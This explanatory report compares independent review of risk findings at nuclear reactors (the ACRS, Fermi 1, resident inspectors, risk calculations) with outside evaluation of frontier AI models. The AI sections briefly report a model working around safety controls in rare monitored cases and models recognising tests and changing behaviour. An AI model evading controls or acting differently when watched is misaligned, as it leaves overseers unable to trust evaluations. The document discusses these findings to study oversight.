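# Independent review of operator risk findings in nuclear power and frontier AI

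## What independent review checks, and the four conditions it depends on

An operator risk finding is a company's conclusion about how dangerous its technology is, together with the evidence for it. In nuclear power, the operator, which lawyers call the licensee, is the company that runs the reactor. In frontier AI, the field of the most capable general-purpose models, it is the company that develops the model. In an independent review, people who neither work for the operator nor take direction from it check the finding.

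American reactor operators have been subject to outside review for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, dates from 1975, when it took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work. Outside review of AI models is only a few years old, and some proposals for managing AI risk draw openly on nuclear practice. In both fields, reviewers start from material the operator has produced.

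### Why the evidence comes from the operator

Nuclear power deliberately divides safety work between operators and regulators. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, places the prime responsibility for safety on whoever runs the activity and leaves regulation to national governments. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit of the NRC by Congress's investigative office, describes a similar division in American law.

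The volume of activity also limits what a regulator can check. A plant runs around the clock, and its operator typically writes several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. When GAO wrote, the NRC had about 2,900 staff and oversaw 104 licensed reactors, so it inspected the equipment and activities that mattered most for safety and gave some of the rest little attention. NRC rules require operators to provide complete and accurate information, and the NRC told GAO that it had to rely heavily on that information. GAO replied that the NRC should not rely unduly on operators' obligation to provide it.

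An AI developer holds still more of the evidence. When developers release a model, they publish their tests and safety findings in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. It could test snapshots from different stages of training and a version without safeguards. Only Anthropic could monitor the model's use inside the company, where it found rare cases of the model working around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

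The operator also has reasons to read its evidence favourably. An idle reactor earns nothing, and a low risk figure can help an operator get what it wants from the regulator. In a report for the NRC, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) gathered recent accident-frequency estimates for 61 American reactors. Most came from applications in which operators asked to change a requirement, such as how long equipment may stay out of service, and supplied the estimates to support their requests.

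*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict at AI companies, which pursue capability, speed and market position while judging whether their own systems are too risky to release. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. The paper also describes two problems that have little to do with money: developers have a limited view of how their systems might cause harm outside the company, and close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they have an interest of their own. Still, the argument does not assume that developers are dishonest. An interested party's finding may well be right, but a reader cannot tell from the finding alone.

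### What a reactor operator's finding looks like

The usual tool is probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often accidents will happen from how often trouble starts and how often the safeguards then fail. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sets out the steps. Analysts name the outcome to avoid, normally damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They list the initiating events that could cause it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate the frequency of each. They then use event trees to trace how the plant might respond, fault trees to break each safeguard down into the parts whose failure would disable it, and a separate analysis to assess human error.

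Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Suppose also that the backup safeguards fail on 1 such occasion in 10,000. Then:

core damage frequency = 0.1 per year × 0.0001 = 0.00001 per year

That is one core-damaging accident in 100,000 years of running the reactor. A full assessment repeats this calculation for every initiating event and adds the results to get the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year.

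Errors in such a calculation usually come from its assumptions, such as that safeguards fail independently, and rarely from the multiplication. Suppose the safeguards are two backup pumps, either of which could cool the core, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts, which is the figure above. But suppose they also share a weakness, such as the same maintenance mistake made on both, that disables the pair once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of losing both then rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the core damage frequency rises to about 1.1 in 10,000 a year, eleven times the first answer.

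Analysts can also leave an initiating event off the list. The large American study that the NRC published in 1975 covered that year's fire at the Browns Ferry plant only superficially, and detailed fire models came later. In 1990 French analysts showed that, under some conditions, a reactor at low power or shut down could be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power. The NRC then commissioned its own studies.

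The operators' estimates of core damage frequency that Siu and colleagues gathered run from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, with a median near 5 in 100,000. The historical rate is higher, at roughly 3 in 10,000, because American power reactors of the standard type had suffered one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. But a single accident is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000, a range that includes the operators' median. Siu and colleagues also object that reactors differ too much from one another, and have changed too much since 1979, for one average to describe them. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but it also makes them hard to check against experience.

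The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained in an early critique that the NRC required plant owners to calculate these numbers but set no minimum standards for doing so, and that the results were too optimistic. A 2009 NRC guide endorses technical standards for the calculations.

Core damage frequency has faults, but it has an agreed meaning. The NRC uses it as a stand-in for one of its public safety goals, that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer that people nearby face from other causes. The NRC also uses one in a million a year as the marker for a small increase in the frequency. It never bases a decision on this figure alone. It also weighs safety margins and layers of backup protection, which is sensible because GAO found that the NRC's own estimate for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was flawed and too low.

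### What an AI developer's finding looks like

An AI developer compares a model's test scores with a threshold and then makes a judgement. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 through automated tests and tests run by people, and compared the results with two thresholds of its own. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

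The company reached a rating of "low" in a similar way for the risk that the model would automate AI research. It found that the model fell well short of its own researchers and engineers, and that the model was not speeding up the company's research beyond the existing trend. METR, a private outside organisation, tested the model and agreed. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a more definite criterion, a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI, and reported no such doubling.

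A developer can also use judgement to set a score aside. On a test of planning covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic links to its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models had apparently reached the test's ceiling and the people they were influencing were simulated. Those are reasonable grounds, but an outsider would still want to examine them, since the score alone suggested that the model had reached the threshold.

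Frontier AI developers don't calculate a "low" risk rating by multiplying probabilities, and their field has no agreed equivalent of core damage frequency. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that British nuclear regulation has numerical limits for unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds and measure against inconsistent baselines. Two developers can therefore both write "low" and mean different things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on whether it had stated its risk tolerance fully in numbers.

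*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is one attempt to fill the gap. It offers a six-step method, with AI-assisted cyberattack as its trial case, for estimating risk in terms such as annual damage in dollars. A regulator could compare such an estimate with a limit, and later harm could show that the estimate was wrong. One reason to doubt that these estimates will be precise is that data on severe AI accidents are scarce, whereas nuclear analysts have long records on pumps and valves. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody may yet have conceived of some of the relevant events, in which case analysts cannot assign them probabilities. Nuclear analysts have faced this problem too, for example with fires, but they knew the purpose and parts of the machine they were studying.

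Unlike pumps, AI models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit and linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without this information, a reader does not know how much to discount a good score.

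### Who finds, who checks and who decides

The operator makes the finding, a reviewer checks it, and an authority decides whether the reactor may run or the model may launch. One body can hold two of these roles. The NRC both inspects reactors and decides whether they may operate. An AI developer usually makes the finding and also decides whether to launch. Anthropic, for example, says its outside testers' input contributes to the launch decision, but the company makes that decision itself.

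The reviewers include government bodies, industry organisations and private evaluators. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a committee of experts established by US law to advise the NRC. Resident inspectors are NRC employees based at a single nuclear plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) organises peer reviews in the United States, in which staff from other operators assess a plant. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does the same internationally. CAISSI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, previously called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for the British government. METR and Apollo Research are private evaluators, non-governmental organisations that test other companies' models.

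Some of these bodies only advise. The ACRS can tell the NRC that a safety case is weak, but the NRC may still proceed. Advice can still change what an operator does. According to Brundage and colleagues, UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. But a reviewer who can only advise depends on the developer choosing to act, as these developers did.

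Some reviewers repeat or extend the operator's tests, as METR did with Mythos 5.1 and as the NRC does when it runs its own computer models of a plant's accident risk. Others review the argument that leads from the tests to the conclusion. For example, METR published an independent review of the argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the risk of the company's models acting against human interests was very low. A risk report is a developer's written case that a model's risk is at a stated level.

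The two kinds of work catch different mistakes. In the invented reactor example, a reviewer who retested the pumps would learn whether each really fails once in 100 attempts. A reviewer of the argument would ask whether one mistake could disable both pumps and whether the list included fire, but might have to trust the pump figures.

### Funding, access, time and power to delay

The value of a review depends on four conditions. One is funding, which covers both who pays the reviewer and who chooses it. The choice can matter more than the payment. According to GAO, fees from the nuclear industry covered about $546 million of the NRC's $626 million budget for fiscal year 2004, but no operator could switch to a more lenient regulator. An AI developer, by contrast, can replace a private evaluator it dislikes. Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose their financial ties and work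 on standard terms that prevent developers from shopping around. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a part in governing the company, has had the power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

Access covers what the reviewer may see and what the reviewer may publish. A reviewer with black-box access sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. White-box access extends to the model's internal workings or its weights, the numbers set by training. Anthropic's 43% figure for test awareness came from white-box work; a black-box tester would have had only the model's words and actions. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence what is published afterwards. A reviewer who has full access but may not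 publish can help the operator improve, but gives the public no new reason for confidence.

Independent review also depends on how long the review lasts and when it begins. A resident inspector works at the plant all year. Pre-deployment testing of an AI model has to fit between when the model is ready to test and when it is released to the public. If the developer has already announced the release date, the findings of even a thorough review arrive when they are hardest to act on. Reviews also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want new releases and serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews.

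Power to delay is a reviewer's legal or practical ability to postpone or stop a reactor's operation or a model's launch. The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke an operating licence. In the 28 years to 2004, it ordered an operating plant to shut down once, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep on duty. The count alone doesn't show whether operators usually give way before the NRC has to issue an order or the NRC is reluctant to use the power. A reviewer with no legal power may have some practical power, because a public objection can make a launch embarrassing. That works only if the reviewer may publish the objection before the launch and the developer cares about the embarrassment.

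## The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is older than the NRC, the agency it advises. Its members are part-time experts who review proposed safety standards and applications for new reactors, and publish their advice. They cannot refuse a licence. Their influence comes from a law Congress passed in 1957, after the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) overrode the committee's advice on a reactor near Detroit and kept that advice from the public.

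### From two advisory groups to one

In June 1947 the AEC, which then ran the country's nuclear programme, set up an expert Reactor Safeguards Committee to assess reactor hazards. In late 1950 it added the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems to study where reactors should go. The two jobs overlapped because the safe distance between a reactor and a town depends on what can go wrong inside the reactor. According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, the AEC merged the groups in July 1953 under the present name.

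The merged committee had no statutory basis. The AEC appointed its members, decided which reactors they would review and could keep their advice secret. This mattered less while most reactors were government-owned and on remote land. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, which wanted to build near their customers. It also gave the AEC the job of both encouraging and regulating those companies.

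### Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named Enrico Fermi 1, was to be a fast breeder reactor, cooled by liquid sodium and designed to make more fuel than it used.

This design had a hazard that ordinary American reactors largely avoid. In those reactors, the cooling water also slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so a loss of water tends to stop the reaction. A fast reactor works without slowing its neutrons, and its fuel is much more concentrated. If the fuel melted and slumped together, the reaction could surge, perhaps violently enough to break open the containment building. Melting was a concern in 1956 because part of the core of EBR-I, a small experimental fast reactor in Idaho,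 had melted during a test the previous November.

In a letter to the AEC that June, the committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. It also had no facts or calculations clearly showing that the reactor would be unsafe there. More experiments might supply the missing information, but the committee doubted that the results would arrive in time unless the AEC expanded and sped up its research on fast reactors.

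The committee objected that the evidence was insufficient, but had not found that the reactor was dangerous. Only new evidence can answer such an objection, so it is hard to rebut. It is also easy to put off, because that evidence may turn up later.

On 4 August 1956 the AEC granted a conditional construction permit, with one commissioner, Thomas Murray, dissenting. The company could build the plant, but it would have to resolve the safety questions before the AEC would let it operate. The AEC expected research and construction to go on at the same time. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, was also keen to show that private industry would build nuclear plants without waiting for the government.

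The public learned of the committee's doubts because Murray mentioned them that summer at a congressional hearing on the AEC's budget. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked for the letter. The AEC offered it only if Anderson kept it confidential. Anderson refused and alerted the governor of Michigan, and the letter eventually became public in the dispute that followed.

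Congress responded in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which is better known for limiting what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. The act wrote the committee into law and required it to review every application for a power reactor. It also required a public hearing in each case and made the committee's reports public. The committee had no veto, but the AEC could no longer choose whether to consult it or whether to publish its advice.

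Meanwhile, a group of labour unions, including the United Auto Workers, contested the permit. The AEC held a hearing and upheld its decision in 1959. A federal appeals court overturned the permit the next year, ruling that the AEC needed a firmer finding of safety before allowing construction. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two, holding that the AEC could leave its definitive finding until the company applied to operate the plant.

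Justice William Douglas, dissenting, warned that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The majority replied in effect that the company had built at its own risk and that the AEC remained free to refuse the second licence. That was true in law, but following advice to wait costs an applicant much less before construction than after it, and a regulator will find it harder to refuse an applicant once the plant is built.

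On 5 October 1966, while Fermi 1 was running at a small fraction of full power, a loose metal plate at the bottom of the reactor vessel blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel. The plate was one of several that the designers had added late as a safety measure in case fuel melted. Parts of two fuel assemblies melted. Operators shut the reactor down, and the accident caused no dangerous release outside the plant. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

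The melt showed that fuel in this reactor could melt, and that ten more years of design and review had missed the part that caused it. Some critics of nuclear power have treated this as proof that the committee was right in 1956. But the committee's larger fear was that melted fuel would collapse together and explode, which did not happen. The accident can't rule that out either, since little fuel melted and the reactor was at low power. Even if the reactor had run perfectly for thirty years, the committee could still have been right that nobody in June 1956 had enough evidence to promise that it would.

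### How a review runs

The committee's review of a new reactor starts when the NRC refers the company's application to it. The NRC's staff examine the application first and write a safety evaluation, so the committee usually works from both the application and the evaluation. It runs few tests of its own, so it mostly reviews the safety argument and accepts many of the measurements without checking them.

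A subcommittee of members with relevant expertise reviews the material with the applicant's engineers and the NRC staff, often over several meetings. Members ask why the designers left out a particular accident, what experiment supports a computer model or how much margin remains if a figure is wrong, and they can request more documents. They may close a session to protect trade secrets or security information, but most of the committee's meetings are open, according to the NRC's official description, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Anyone may ask to make a statement. The NRC asks for five days' notice where practicable and sets aside time for members of the public at each meeting, according to its *2025 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Meeting Schedule and Related Documents*.

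The full committee then hears a shorter version of the case, debates it and agrees on a letter report. A member who disagrees can add comments. Individual members' remarks in a meeting have no official weight. The NRC's July transcript, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), records the standing rule that the committee speaks only through its published letters.

At that meeting, on 8 and 9 July, members discussed with NRC staff a proposed overhaul of the rules for reactor licensing, oversight and siting. Their letter to the NRC's chairman, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), is dated 24 July, 15 days after the meeting ended. Much of the work had come earlier, though. The committee acknowledged the help of a number of closed subcommittee sessions, so outsiders could read its conclusion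 without having heard all of the questioning behind it.

NRC managers normally answer the committee's letters in writing and explain which recommendations the staff will follow. The duty to answer has been firmer when the committee recommends a new regulation. The NRC's *§ 2.809 Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* requires the Commission, the group of up to five commissioners who head the NRC, to reply within 90 days. The Commission must state whether it will carry out, study or defer the recommendation, and give reasons if it declines.

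### Who sits on the committee

The law that created the committee, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2039*, allows up to fifteen members. The Commission appoints them for four-year terms, and they choose their own chairman. They receive a fee for each day they work, plus travel expenses.

Committee work is part-time but demanding. The NRC (2026) advertised for candidates in May 2026. PolicyRisk's summary of the notice, *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*, puts the commitment at about 100 days a year, with a cap of 130 paid days. Members are paid, despite the summary's title. Candidates must pass a security check and meet federal and NRC rules on financial conflicts of interest. Some must sell shares or give up contracts and research grants to comply, and members may also have to report their financial transactions.

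Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the number of experts who can serve on the committee. The people who know most about a new type of reactor have often worked for a company that designs one, or for a laboratory funded by such a company. Because the post is part-time, members can keep a career elsewhere and don't depend on the NRC for a living, but that career can create a conflict of interest.

The committee's funding and membership are well protected from the companies it reviews, which don't choose the members, set their fees or decide whether they serve another term. The committee is also separate from the NRC's staff and reports directly to the Commission. It is less protected from the Commission, which appoints the members, provides the committee's budget and decides how much work to send it beyond what the law requires.

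### How advice without a veto changes a decision

An applicant who expects hard questions has reason to fix a weakness before the meeting. An unfavourable letter becomes part of the public record, and opponents of the plant can use it at a hearing or in court. The law also requires the committee to report on each new power reactor, so the NRC must wait for that report before issuing the licence. Members can therefore delay an applicant by asking for another analysis, even though they have no power to order a delay.

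A dispute in 1966 shows how much influence the committee could have. Companies were then applying to build reactors several times larger than those in service. Reviewers had generally assumed that the containment building would hold even if the core melted. Committee members came to doubt this while reviewing two of the new designs, Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point 2 in New York. A large core gives off so much heat after shutdown that melted fuel might break through the building. If so, safety depended on preventing the core from melting.

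The committee pressed for better emergency core cooling, the backup systems that flood the core with water when normal cooling fails. It also considered a general letter asking that future reactors have protection against a melted core. AEC officials worried about the effect on the industry and persuaded the committee to delay the letter while a task force studied the problem. Emergency cooling became central to both reactor design and the AEC's reviews. The committee had changed reactor design without a veto, but the episode also shows that the AEC could still influence the contents of the committee's reports nine years after Congress made them public.

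The committee's influence on policy is easier to trace. After the Three Mile Island accident, it drew up the first set of numerical safety goals for American nuclear plants. According to the NRC's history of the committee, these were the basis for the agency's later work on a safety goal policy, which includes the cancer-risk goal described in the previous section. The NRC took several years to settle its policy and did not simply adopt the committee's figures, but they gave it a specific proposal to debate.

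### Whether the reviews duplicate the staff's work

Before the committee takes up an application, the NRC's staff have usually spent far more time on it than the committee will. Critics therefore ask what a second review adds and whether every application needs one.

In 1979 the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, recommended that the advisory committee no longer have to review every licence application, so that members could spend their time where they could do the most good. It also proposed strengthening the committee with a larger staff for independent analysis and the right to take part in licensing hearings as a party. The committee would have gained the power to make the agency respond formally to any safety issue it raised, and to start the process of making a new regulation. The Kemeny commission wanted members to remain part-time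 because it thought full-time government jobs might compromise their independence.

Congress kept the committee's compulsory reviews. The 90-day rule gave the committee a weaker version of one of the powers the Kemeny Commission had proposed. The committee could recommend a regulation and get an answer, but it could not start a rulemaking itself.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, revived the complaint after more than 35 interviews. Its report described subcommittee and full committee meetings that covered the same ground, and recommended combining them. It also recommended placeholder dates in the schedule, so that an applicant who was ready would not have to wait for an opening. It urged the Commission to direct members towards issues that were new and important for safety, and to refer particular technical questions to them before a full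 review began. These proposals were meant to make the committee run better, and the last could also bring its advice early enough for an applicant to use it at low cost.

A 2026 bill, the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, brought the argument back to Congress. Only Congress can remove the reviews that the law requires.

Defenders of the committee respond that a second review is worthwhile because committee members are in a different position from the NRC staff. Staff members work within the agency's schedule and habits, and they negotiate with an applicant for months or years. Committee members join the review late, do not report to anyone who wrote the staff's evaluation, and must publish their conclusions. As with the two pumps in the previous section, a second check adds most when it does not share the first one's weaknesses. The committee is therefore most useful when members question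 assumptions that the applicant and staff share. The critics are right that a review adds little if it repeats the staff's checks with the staff's documents and methods.

Neither side has good figures for how many serious faults the committee found that the staff had missed, or how many weeks its reviews added to the typical licence. The dispute over emergency cooling is evidence that the committee can catch something important, but it is sixty years old, and people remember it because it mattered. They are less likely to remember the hundreds of uneventful reviews. Some of those may have been a waste of time, and others may have been uneventful because the applicant had prepared for the committee's questions.

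By 2026 the NRC's leaders were praising the committee while supporting a narrower role for it. According to an NRC transcript of a public meeting that year, a speaker for the agency thanked members for concentrating on new technologies and gave two recent examples of where their work had added value.

### The narrowing since May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set deadlines of 18 months for deciding on an application for a new reactor and one year for deciding whether an existing reactor could keep running. Section 4(b) called for reducing the committee's functions to the minimum the law requires and focusing its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel and noteworthy", according to the NRC's *731st Special Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2025), a notice for a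 meeting that November.

The committee began applying the instruction without waiting for a new regulation. ACRS minutes show that it started in June 2025, within weeks of the order. In February 2026 it reported that it was still concentrating on the functions required by statute (ACRS, 2026).

The regulation took longer. A Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) timetable from that December gave its date as 21 April 2026, but the NRC did not publish it until 17 November 2026 (91 FR 73647). The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a list from February, had called it a "rescission" of the committee's functions, but it was published under the milder title "Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions".

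It is a direct final rule, so the agency skips the usual step of publishing a proposal first. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an analysis for investors, gives 17 December as the deadline for comments and 1 February 2027 as the date the rule takes effect. If the NRC receives significant adverse comments, it must withdraw the rule. The rule had therefore not taken effect in early December 2026, but the committee had already been working in a similar way for about a year and a half.

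The rule mainly removes reviews that the NRC had added to the committee's duties over the years. Those that Congress imposed remain.

| Subject of review | Until now | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit or operating licence for a new power reactor | The law requires a review | No change |
| Construction permit or operating licence for a testing reactor | The law requires a review | No change |
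| Proposed reactor safety standards | The law requires the committee's advice | No change |
| Licence renewal for an operating reactor | NRC regulations require a review | Only if the Commission asks |
| Renewal of an early site permit, design certification or manufacturing licence | NRC regulations require a review | Only if the Commission asks |
| General safety studies that the committee starts itself | The committee may begin them | The Commission must approve |

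The rule also cuts the committee's three-yearly review of the NRC's safety research. Gayed lists the 90-day reply among the powers the rule cuts back. Kemeny's group had proposed freeing the committee from compulsory reviews and giving it more power to raise its own issues. The new rule removes some of the compulsory work but also reduces the committee's power to choose its own subjects.

The remaining reviews will also be narrower. Members are to consider only the parts of a reactor that matter for safety and questions that are new or noteworthy. They are not to review emergency planning beyond the site, physical security or routine radiation protection. An application like Fermi 1's would still go to the committee, and the committee's letter would still be public. A reactor that looks familiar is a harder case. In 1966 the committee's important question concerned an old assumption about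 containment that had become unsafe as reactors grew larger. Whether members could raise such a question now would depend on who decides what counts as new.

For factory-built reactors, the rule is meant to avoid repeated reviews of the same design. The committee would examine the design when a company seeks a licence to manufacture it, and later applications to install the reactor at particular sites would not reopen settled questions. This makes sense if the reactors are identical, but any mistake missed in the first review will then be in all of them.

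The largest practical change is to licence renewals, which let a reactor run for another 20 years. Gayed reports that 85 are coming up and calls the committee's part in them a bottleneck. Gayed also reports that the NRC estimates savings of only 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel per renewal, or about 7,400 hours and $2 million across all 85. The cuts to the research reviews account for nearly ten times as many hours, 73,100, worth $16.1 million. Hours of work are a poor measure of delay, since a short review can hold up a licence for months if it has to wait for a meeting. Gayed asserts that the reviews added months but gives no figures.

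The case for dropping these reviews is that the committee has seen many renewals and NRC staff know the plants well. But the plants are getting older. No American power reactor has yet reached 60 years, although Gayed writes of reactors that have run safely for forty or sixty. The oldest still in service started up in 1969, and some operators now want permission to run for 80 years. How steel, concrete and cables behave at that age is arguably a new safety issue. Under the rule, the Commission may still send such a case to the committee, but it will decide whether to do so, as the AEC did before 1957.

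The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, has endorsed the change. In the agency's announcement, reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), Halnon called the rule "reflective of our mission" to advise on advanced reactors. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would help the agency make timely decisions. Halnon knows the committee's workload better than any outsider, so his endorsement of the change is some evidence in its favor. But the NRC, which appoints the committee's members, issued the announcement, and the president had already ordered the change.

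## Resident inspectors at American reactors

Resident inspectors work at the plant, while members of the ACRS know a reactor mainly from documents and meetings. The inspectors can therefore compare an operator's account of its plant with what they see there, on any day and without an appointment.

### How inspectors came to work at the plants

Until the late 1970s, inspectors travelled to reactors from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing for and evaluating visits, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). For most of the year, the government learned about a plant from the operator's records.

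In June 1974 the AEC began a two-year trial in which two inspectors moved close to the plants and covered four reactor sites between them. The NRC studied the results in 1977, approved a permanent programme and began with 20 sites. It wanted inspectors who knew the condition of each plant and could verify for themselves how staff and equipment performed. It also hoped they would improve its response to incidents.

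The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 at first slowed the programme. By the end of September the NRC had 40 inspectors on site against a goal of 49, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident. It planned to have 157 a year later, 135 of them at operating reactors. Its action plan after the accident called for at least one resident at every site and more at sites with several reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that every operating site had a resident by 1981. An early NRC staff proposal went further, asking for an extra resident for each reactor, because the staff were less confident in operators' safety performance than they wanted to be.

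### What a resident does

Every operating plant now has at least two residents, one of them senior. *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies that NRC staff prepared for the Commission, counts 119 residents at 57 locations, about 4% of the NRC's employees.

A resident usually starts the day in the control room, reading the operators' log and asking about anything unusual overnight. The resident also looks through new reports of equipment problems and may sit in on the plant's planning meetings. Much of the week goes to scheduled inspections, such as checking that a safety system's valves and switches are in the right positions, looking for fire hazards, and watching a pump test or a repair. Residents also respond to events, take safety complaints from plant workers, and make some visits at night and on weekends. The NRC publishes their results in quarterly reports.

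A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires an operator to open its premises, records and activities to NRC inspectors and to provide them with rent-free office space. Once inspectors have met the plant's security and radiation safety requirements, they have the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An operator can prepare for a scheduled team visit from the regional office more easily than for a resident inspector, who may walk into any room on any day.

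Even so, two people can check only samples, and much of what they read is still the operator's own account.

### From an observation to a coloured finding

Since 2000 the NRC has assessed plants through its Reactor Oversight Process, which combines inspections with performance data that operators report. The process replaced a grading system that critics considered inconsistent and subjective.

When an inspector notices a problem, the NRC asks whether the operator failed to meet a requirement or standard that it could reasonably have met. A failure that is more than minor becomes a finding, and the NRC gives it a colour to show its safety significance. For many reactor safety findings, the colour depends on how much the failure raised the core damage frequency.

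| Colour | Safety significance | Increase in core damage frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resident discovers a backup pump that could not have started for the past month. While the pump was out, the plant's core damage frequency was higher by 6 in 100,000 a year. The fault lasted a twelfth of a year, so the increase averaged over the year is:

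0.00006 × 1/12 = 0.000005

The increase is 5 in a million, which makes this a white finding. If the pump had been out of service for only four days, the increase would have been about 0.7 in a million and the finding would have been green. The colour can therefore depend on when the pump broke, which may be hard to establish, and the operator can contest the NRC's estimate.

An operator must correct the problem behind a green finding, but the finding does not bring extra inspection. White, yellow and red findings can move a reactor into a category that brings extra inspection. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors* (Davies, 2026) reported that five reactors were in the second of the five categories for 2025.

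### What a resident can decide alone

A resident inspector can go almost anywhere in the plant, request documents, question staff and tell the operator about a problem on the spot. The operator often fixes the problem then, but a resident cannot order a shutdown or tell the operator how to run the reactor.

An inspector needs other people's agreement to take an issue further. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, the NRC expects an inspector to brief a supervisor, and the inspector may investigate an apparent violation if management agrees and resources allow. More senior staff review any finding that may be worse than green. Headquarters decides whether to order a plant to shut down.

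This chain of approval makes decisions more consistent, but a supervisor could use it to suppress a finding. The Inspector General investigated a complaint that one supervisor had done so and did not substantiate it. The supervisor and at least one inspector had sometimes disagreed, but the supervisor had later accepted or acted on some of the inspector's positions. The NRC had issued one of the disputed violations as an "observation", a milder category, and the operator had not resolved it when the investigation ended. The Inspector General identified no safety concern in that case. Staff who are overruled can file a formal dissent.

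### Keeping a distance from the plant

Residents usually live near the plant, and they may come to trust the employees they see every day too much or avoid disputes with them. The NRC discourages residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and residents must disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors. Federal ethics rules also restrict the investments that NRC employees may hold. Some employees have broken these rules. In a May 2025 report, the NRC Office of the Inspector General listed an investigation of prohibited securities holdings.

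The NRC also limits how long a resident may stay at one plant. The limit was seven years from 1997, but NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025), dated 16 September, raised it to ten because the Commission was having trouble filling the posts. The Inspector General had already found the NRC's guidance inconsistent because one document set a firm seven-year limit and another allowed exceptions. The NRC responded by removing the firm limit and keeping the exceptions.

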